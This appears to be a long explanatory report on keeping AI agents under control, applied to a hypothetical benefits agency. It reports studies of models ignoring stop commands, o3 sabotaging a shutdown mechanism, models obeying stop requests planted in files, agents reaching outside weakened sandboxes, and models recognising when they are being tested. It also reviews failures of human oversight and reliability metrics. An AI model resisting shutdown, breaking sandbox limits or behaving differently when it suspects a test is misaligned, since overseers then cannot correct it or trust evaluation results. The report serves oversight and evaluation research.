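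A closer model is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane and speed by themselves for long periods. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but was amended to allow up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

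When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand") and keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started unless there is a severe failure. It slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and may not drive off again without manual input.

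By these figures, a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) that holds its speed for the ten seconds covers 361 metres, then needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. It therefore reaches its safe state about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the first request for the driver to take over. The ten seconds are a minimum, which protects the driver from a car that starts to stop too soon. The clause sets no maximum, so a manufacturer that allowed 15 seconds would not breach it.

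According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the override also has conditions. Steering, or braking harder than the system does, normally overrides it. The steering input must exceed a threshold, so that accidental knocks don't count, and the car may weaken or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. The drafters evidently decided that an unconditional right to intervene would sometimes kill people. The test plan has to list these exceptions beforehand, because a tester who expected every override to succeed would record some of them as failures.

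The regulation requires the car to log specified events, including every activation, deactivation, transition demand, suppressed input and minimum risk manoeuvre. Each entry needs a reason, a date, a time accurate to one second and a way to identify the software version. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering and keep it retrievable after a crash. A testing body checks the car against the regulation, and a type of car that does not meet the requirements is not approved.

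The benefits agency could copy this structure for claims that the agent cannot finish. The agent would ask for a caseworker, repeat the request more urgently after a set time, and put the claim on hold if no caseworker took it. The ten-second wait would not suit the agency, because a held claim cannot cause a collision but may make a family miss the rent. The right waiting time depends on the payment calendar.

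### Do current models obey a stop command?

No regulation of this kind covers language-model agents, but researchers have begun to measure the first indicator. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, added a request to stop and asked a model for its next move. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first have a controller program check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They counted any reply that postponed, refused or proposed further work as non-compliance.

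The study tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions of real developers with a coding agent (SWE-chat). Using six wordings of the instruction at ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 trials. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on the software repairs, 3.6 per cent on the command-line jobs and 1.4 per cent on the developer sessions. Four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had no failures on the developer sessions.

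The signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues had earlier sent the same requests as plain text, with no named operator and no way to verify the sender. In a separate trial, they tested whether models would stop by mistake, planting a false stop request in files and query results that the models read during command-line jobs.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
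|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures in the table come from Terminal-Bench 2. A model that stops readily also tends to stop for people with no authority over it if it can't check who sent the stop request. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. The benefits agency therefore needs a stop channel that claimants can't write to.

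On the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. The failure rate also varied with the wording of the request. A plain request to stop failed in 2.7 per cent of trials in these sessions, compared with 0.3 per cent when the message was that the requesting team had cancelled the task. For Qwen, the plain request failed in 18.2 per cent of trials.

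Timing had no consistent effect. On the software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. On the command-line jobs, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent. An agency that tested only one wording at one point in a claim could easily pick a combination that makes its agent look more compliant than it is.

Counting refusals would not be enough either. In most failures on the software repairs and command-line jobs, the model proposed its next piece of work without saying that it was refusing, so a monitor that searched the log for words of refusal would have missed these failures.

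The experiment measured only the models' replies, and the researchers blocked any commands that the models proposed. A reply of "terminate" doesn't prove that a process has ended for good. The researchers also didn't measure the time taken to reach a safe state or the work left half-done, and all their tasks were in software development. The 1.4 per cent rate therefore can't be used to predict results for benefit claims, but it is a good reason to have a way of stopping the agent other than a typed instruction.

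### Disposition or conflicting instructions

If a model carries on after a stop command, it may have a general tendency to avoid shutdown, or it may have received two conflicting instructions. The dispute over these explanations goes back to a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

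A Google DeepMind team rebuilt the set-up and ran it 1,000 times per condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports that the model complied at once in 7 per cent of runs. That rose to 84 per cent when the model was warned in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, and to 100 per cent when the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else and told the model what to do next. It stayed at 100 per cent when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

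The same instructions ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. The 7 per cent cannot be compared with Palisade's figures, because the team counted any delay as a failure, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to finish the task and could not tell which instruction ranked higher. It thought the set-up showed a risk of accidents but was too noisy to reveal a drive to survive. In a follow-up that Palisade ran at about the same time, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. Palisade's wording also worked less well than the DeepMind team's when the team tried it in its own set-up. The team did not claim that its instructions would work in every setting.

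A commenter on the post disagreed with this explanation, arguing that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable system will tend to work out that it should avoid being stopped. In the commenter's view, the clear instruction outweighed that reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a system might find useful, and training on longer tasks will probably strengthen the reasoning.

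One of the post's authors replied that a model can infer that a shutdown would prevent its current task without acquiring a general wish to preserve itself, and that this narrower inference explains all the results. The commenter answered that the narrower inference was the original worry, since a system that thinks harder will apply it in more situations. They agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether a habit of removing obstacles to the current task will spread, which an experiment with one task can't settle.

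The later data from Biyani and colleagues don't show which explanation is right either. A separate model sorted the reasons that the tested models gave for carrying on. In the developer sessions, the models put the task first in 26 per cent of failures and described the request as suspicious in 21 per cent. In the software repairs, they gave no reason in 52 per cent of failures. Putting the task first is consistent with both explanations, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. All the goals in these tests came from the task instructions, so the results don't show how a model that had picked up its own goals in training would behave.

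The benefits agency can act before the dispute is resolved. It can add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions saying that a verified stop outranks every claim, then run the stop test again. If the failures disappear across many kinds of claim, ambiguity was probably the main cause. If some remain, better wording is not enough, and the agency has to rely on cutting the agent's access from outside.

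### Actions outside a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. It is a technical form of the scope list, and testers can weaken it on purpose to see whether an agent stays inside when it could leave. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from such a test of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The figure was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The fall from 39 per cent is large, but the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is too small to rank the two newer models.

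The measured rate can change several times over depending on what the tester counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. An inspector would report a rate of 20 per cent or more for these models by counting every boundary crossing, but a much lower rate by counting only misuse. The benefits agency should probably record both. Opening a folder by mistake is different from using the password inside it, but the data protection officer will want to know about both events.

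A model's set-up matters as much as the model itself. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment reduced the share of cases in which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. These included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes. A 96 per cent reduction would lower a rate of 30 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A scope rate therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and checks, and the agency cannot use the rate from a developer's report if its own set-up is different.

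These tests can themselves go wrong. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In a small number of AISI's own runs, agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. The benefits agency's testers would have to make sure, by some means other than asking the agent, that their dummy payment system had no route to the real one.

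### When a model recognises the test

An agent that passes all six tests may still behave differently at work, because many models can tell when someone is testing them. In a test by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that the company acknowledged this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

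Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ its failure rate when it does and $r_n$ its failure rate when it does not. The rate that the tester observes is

$$r = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_n$$

Suppose that a model ignores 1 per cent of stop commands when it suspects a test and 20 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials ($q = 0.96$), the tester observes a failure rate of 1.8 per cent. Only about 40 of every 1,000 trials would show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. If the same model suspects a test in only a tenth of real claims, it ignores 18 per cent of stop commands in those claims.

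The two failure rates in this example are invented, and the 96 per cent does not show that suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave any better, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Suspicion can also make a result worse. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. Among the failures that came after an advance warning, the share was 89 per cent. A model that mistakes a stop command for a puzzle may try to solve it, even though it would have obeyed the command in real use. The measured rate may therefore be too high or too low, and the tester does not know which.

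One remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the stop request included, the software repairs scored 0.95 and the command-line jobs 0.98. The recorded developer sessions scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 average for transcripts of real use. However, the judges were not the models under test, which may detect tests from different clues.

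The benefits agency has a good supply of such material in its closed claims. Testers could change the personal details, replay the claims up to a random point and insert a stop command. They could also hold drills on the live service, in which a supervisor pauses the agent without notice on a quiet afternoon and the reconciliation program checks every open claim. A drill tests the real registers, the real payment system and the agent's behavior when nothing in particular suggests a test. But drills delay real people's claims, so the agency will hold far fewer of them than the trials it can run on the copy.

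It may become harder to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. Testers often rely on the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a future model stopped mentioning that it suspected a test, testers could not tell from its text whether it no longer suspected one or had only stopped writing its suspicion down.

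## Does human supervision keep a system under control?

An agent that passed every test on the copy of the benefits service would respond to commands, but someone would still have to give the right one in time. Human supervision keeps a system under control only if the supervisor notices an error, understands it, has the time and authority to act, and acts correctly. Many ethics norms and laws, however, treat the presence of a person with authority over a decision as proof of control.

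Each of the four steps depends on the ones before it, so their success rates multiply. If caseworkers succeed at each step in 88 per cent of the cases that reach it, they correct $0.88^4$, or about 60 per cent, of the agent's errors and leave the other 40 per cent uncorrected.

### What oversight policies assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to avoid, because it arguably doesn't apply if a caseworker clicks "approve" on each of the agent's drafts. Requiring "meaningful" involvement is meant to close that gap, but none of the seven documents gives a standard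 for deciding whether an arrangement qualifies.

Green compared the policies with earlier studies rather than running a new experiment. Most of those studies found that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations based on risk scores, but typically to detain defendants instead of releasing them.

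His second objection is that an agency can praise its algorithm when things go well and blame the human reviewer when they don't. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief put the system's error rate at 96 per cent.

### Noticing an error

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its work less. It leads people to overlook problems that the system did not flag, and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

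Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human supervision of a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

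An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so people guarding their own files might do better. But low stakes alone would not explain why the rate fell as sessions got longer.

The same data show that a human check might add little after an automated one. The testers refused six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16.

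People catch far more when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught two threats in three, but about 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the players knew they were being tested. Some players caught threats by refusing nearly every command. Overall, 35.2 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so while blocking at most one safe command in five. A benefits office where 2 per cent of drafts are wrong resembles Anthropic's test more than it resembles the game.

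In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent).

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more without a targeted test. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, as a caseworker does when asking the benefits agent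 "Is this right?"

Participants usually did not realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

People can also miss the failure of a whole system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians an AI for classifying heart sounds and made it steadily less reliable. The physicians' performance also declined. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that their accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent as the AI's fell from 90 per cent to zero. Only 12.5 per cent of the physicians volunteered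 that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked.

### Understanding the decision

A reviewer may see every action an agent proposes and still not know what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The benefits office would have the same problem if its agent asked a caseworker to approve "Update record 4471" without saying that the update cut a payment from €640 to €460.

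Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A mostly accurate benefits agent would build similar trust through ordinary use.

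### Time and authority

People who check some of a system's work carefully may still approve other actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the true share could be higher or lower. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

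*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents, found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

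That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that users caught dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data include no count of harmful actions that users should have interrupted but didn't.

Giving officials formal authority is easier than giving them time. Green points out that officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm. However, they may not feel free to do so. A caseworker who has to justify every override in writing, but can approve a draft with one click, has a reason not to override.

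### Acting correctly

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

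One group of 460 participants decided alone. A second group of 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group of 477 received advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

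The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Their results show some of both, since participants rejected much of the good advice but were also influenced by some of the bad advice.

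The experiment gave participants a reason to accept discrimination, because they were paid for performance and the generic model predicted performance more accurately (about 91 per cent against 85). But real employers create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

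### Where supervision helped

Some people do supervise well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites that contained dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. They were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising the agent in 14 of 16 tasks. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. But supervising also made them concentrate on the agent's path and notice less of the rest of the page.

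In another success Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a tool that scored the risk to children. They may have done better than the radiologists because they could compare the score with the report about the family, while the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people readily found defects when a failed check and a comment pointed to them. The warning's effect seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came first. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

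Supervisors did better in these cases when they had a warning or information from a source other than the agent, and when stopping did little harm. A web user loses little by closing a page, but a caseworker who stops a claim may leave a family without rent money, and usually sees no failed check that would prompt a second look.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the benefits agent drafts decisions on 10,000 claims and gets 2 per cent wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the 200 errors corrects 120 and leaves 80. This assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct decision. If $N$ is the number of claims, $e$ the agent's error rate, $d$ the share of errors the reviewer corrects and $f$ the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes, the number of wrong decisions after review is

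$$W = N\,[\,e(1-d) + (1-e)f\,]$$

With $f$ at 1 per cent, the reviewer makes 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions wrong, and total errors rise from 80 to 178. Review does more harm than good once $f$ exceeds $ed/(1-e)$, which is 1.22 per cent here. Because the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, even a low rate of wrongly changing correct decisions cancels most of the benefit.

Review time also matters. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes per claim to find 60 per cent of the errors, and each further six minutes finds 60 per cent of those that remain. This curve is invented, but real reviewing probably has some kind of diminishing returns. For simplicity, $f$ does not change with review time.

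| Minutes per claim | Total hours | Errors caught | Wrong decisions left, no false alarms | Wrong decisions left, 1% of correct drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 37% | 126 | 224 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 60% | 80 | 178 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 84% | 32 | 130 |

With three minutes per case and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the office pays for 500 hours of review and ends up with more than the 200 wrong decisions it started with.

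A false alarm does less damage if it only sends the claim to a second caseworker. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and also flags 5 per cent of correct drafts. The second caseworker then receives 610 claims, of which 120 are wrong. If that person decides them all correctly, 80 errors remain, and 490 claimants whose drafts were already correct have waited longer. Because about four out of five flags are mistaken, the second caseworker may also start to dismiss them.

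### Indicators of supervisor performance

The example needs values for $d$ and $f$, which most offices don't have. They can easily count how often reviewers agree with the system. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and suggests that many click through by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval, because most prompts are harmless. A perfect reviewer of the benefits agent would approve 98 per cent of its drafts. A reviewer who rejected 2 per cent at random would have the same approval rate, but would catch four errors and reject 196 correct decisions.

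Some of the guidance in Green's survey nevertheless treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A caseworker under such a rule might override correct drafts just to look independent. Four other indicators give better evidence:

- **Detection rate on planted errors.** Testers insert drafts that they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer flags. They should keep them about as rare as real errors, because people search harder when errors are common. At 2 per cent, planting 100 errors takes 5,000 claims. Each planted draft also needs a block that prevents payment if the reviewer misses it.
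- **Share of wrong advice rejected.** This counts final decisions on real claims, so a caseworker who flags an error and then signs the draft anyway fails. A second team has to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's drafts, to establish which were wrong. It will find errors that testers would not have thought to plant, but 1,000 sampled claims will contain only about 20.
- **Share of right advice wrongly overridden.** The same sample gives this figure. The agency has to report it together with the share of wrong advice rejected, because a reviewer who rejects every draft scores 100 per cent on both.
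- **Time to intervene.** The clock starts when the error becomes visible to the reviewer and stops when the correction takes effect. The agency should compare the result with its own deadline, such as the hour when the day's payments leave, and report the share of interventions that came too late.

These indicators miss errors that appear only across many claims. Each choice in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could look reasonable alone, and the discrimination showed up only when the researchers compared thousands of choices. If the benefits agent slightly underpaid disabled claimants, a caseworker who saw one claim at a time could not notice. Someone would have to compare average awards between groups and have the authority to stop the agent on that evidence.

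### Can better design repair supervision?

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, and that supervision would work with clearer screens, trained staff and fewer, better-chosen cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a version of this argument, blaming products that require users to pursue their own goal while also checking every step and foreseeing its consequences. The defenders' view also gains support from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which finds that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, so they may underestimate how well people supervise when they know their work and care about the result.

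Some evidence suggests that better interfaces improve supervision. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Plans are probably wrong or unwelcome more often than single commands, but people also seem to engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole. Letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84 per cent reduction from this approach, which is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

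Giving reviewers more explanation is a less promising remedy. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Results are mixed for "cognitive forcing", which makes reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Green cites studies in which it helped, but it did not stop the decline among the physicians studied by Schlicker and colleagues. Neely reports that in the final stage, physicians who had to judge first scored 52 per cent, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent.

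Training does not reliably protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians trained to use AI worked on six cases and could ignore its suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those who received wrong suggestions on three of the cases had a mean accuracy of 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received no wrong suggestions. Because all the physicians had training, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

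Feedback on a reviewer's own mistakes looks more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. Practice may account for part of the gain, and participants still left almost half the defects unfixed. The result gives the benefits office a reason to tell caseworkers which planted errors they missed.

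Choosing which claims to review could save time. If a risk score picks out 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and these contain 140 of the 200 errors, a reviewer spending 12 minutes on each needs 400 hours and leaves 82 errors. Reviewing all the claims in 1,000 hours leaves almost the same number. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct drafts, the total is 101 errors, compared with 178 when all claims are reviewed. Reviewing 2,000 claims chosen at random would leave 166 errors before counting these false alarms, so the gain depends entirely on how well the score finds errors. The 60 errors outside the selected claims get no review, and they may fall mostly on people with irregular incomes, who would then lose the protection of review. The office would still need a random sample to find out whether this happens.

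Green accepts that research may improve supervision but doubts that it can remove the basic difficulty, which is that agencies adopt a system because it outperforms people and then ask people to check it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before using the algorithm. The benefits agency could gather that evidence by testing the agent alone, caseworkers alone and the two together. If its reviewers caught 60 per cent of the errors but introduced errors into 2 per cent of the correct drafts, the combination would make 276 wrong decisions where the agent alone made 200. Even then, a ban on solely automated decisions would require the reviewers. Green would advise the agency to improve the agent until it no longer needed reviewers to correct it, or not to use it.

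## What is reliability, and which indicators show it?

Before the benefits agency can decide whether its agent needs reviewers, it has to know how reliable the agent is on its own. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The share of test questions a system answers correctly is a different measure, because it omits the period, often the conditions, and sometimes a clear definition of failure.

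The period can be a number of uses instead of a number of hours. If the agent decides each claim wrongly with probability $e$, independently of the others, its reliability over $n$ claims is

$$R(n) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the agent has an 82 per cent chance of deciding ten claims without an error, but only a 13 per cent chance of deciding a hundred without one.

### Failure, envelope and evidence

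Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover how the system reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. If the benefits agent calculates the right payment after opening a neighbour's tax file, it has failed. Pan and colleagues also count a correct conclusion from unsound reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks information and asks for human review. By that rule, an agent that passed every claim to a caseworker would never fail, so the agency should report the share of claims the agent completes alongside its failure rate.

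The agent's operating envelope might cover typed applications from employees, in two languages, while both registers are working. An application from a self-employed person with income from abroad would fall outside it. Suppliers sometimes respond to failures by shrinking the envelope. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and sometimes became hostile in long conversations soon after its preview in 2023. Microsoft limited conversation length, which kept users away from the problem but didn't make the model better at long conversations.

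Evidence of reliability comes from tests before launch and from monitoring and incident records afterwards. It goes out of date when the supplier updates the model or the agency rewrites the agent's instructions, and the agency then has to retest whatever the change affects. The agency also has to test the parts together. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed.

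Researchers disagree about how well the classical definition fits AI agents. Pan and colleagues consider the established methods a usable foundation that needs new measurements. Rabanser and colleagues think the definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because it assumes that failure is clearly defined, the mix of demands is known and operating conditions are fixed. A general-purpose agent may encounter any website or instruction, so nobody can list its demands in advance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure behaviour that engineers associate with reliability, and want others to work on the formal theory in parallel.

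Reliability is easier to measure for the benefits agent than for a general assistant. The agency knows roughly how many claims of each kind arrive, it can list the agent's tools, and benefits law settles much of what counts as a wrong decision. The agency could therefore estimate a failure rate in the classical sense, at least until the model or the rules change.

### Accuracy, robustness, safety and trustworthiness

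Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Most benchmarks calculate it from one run of each task under one set of conditions, so their scores don't measure whether the system would succeed at the same task again.

An agent could process typed payslips almost perfectly for years and fail on photographs of them. It would be reliable on typed payslips, but not robust.

Safety differs from reliability because it concerns harm. An agent that fails on a third of claims and puts those claims on hold is unreliable but may do little damage, while an agent that consistently applies a rule cutting off payments to people in hospital would be reliable but harmful.

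Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because researchers also use it for fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. They also leave out availability and ease of maintenance, since these depend on the servers and software around the agent. A claimant who can't reach the service on payment day would still call it unreliable, so the agency has to measure uptime separately.

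The paper divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It breaks these down into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of $T$ tasks several times and records the share of successes for each task, $p_1$ to $p_T$. The score is

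$$C = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the system succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half the runs.

Suppose two agents each decide test claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. Agent A always gets the same 80 per cent of claims right and the rest wrong, so it scores 1. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of getting each claim right, so it scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. If B decides the same claim eight times, its chance of being right every time is $0.8^8$, or about 17 per cent. For A, that chance is 100 per cent on the claims it gets right and zero on the others.

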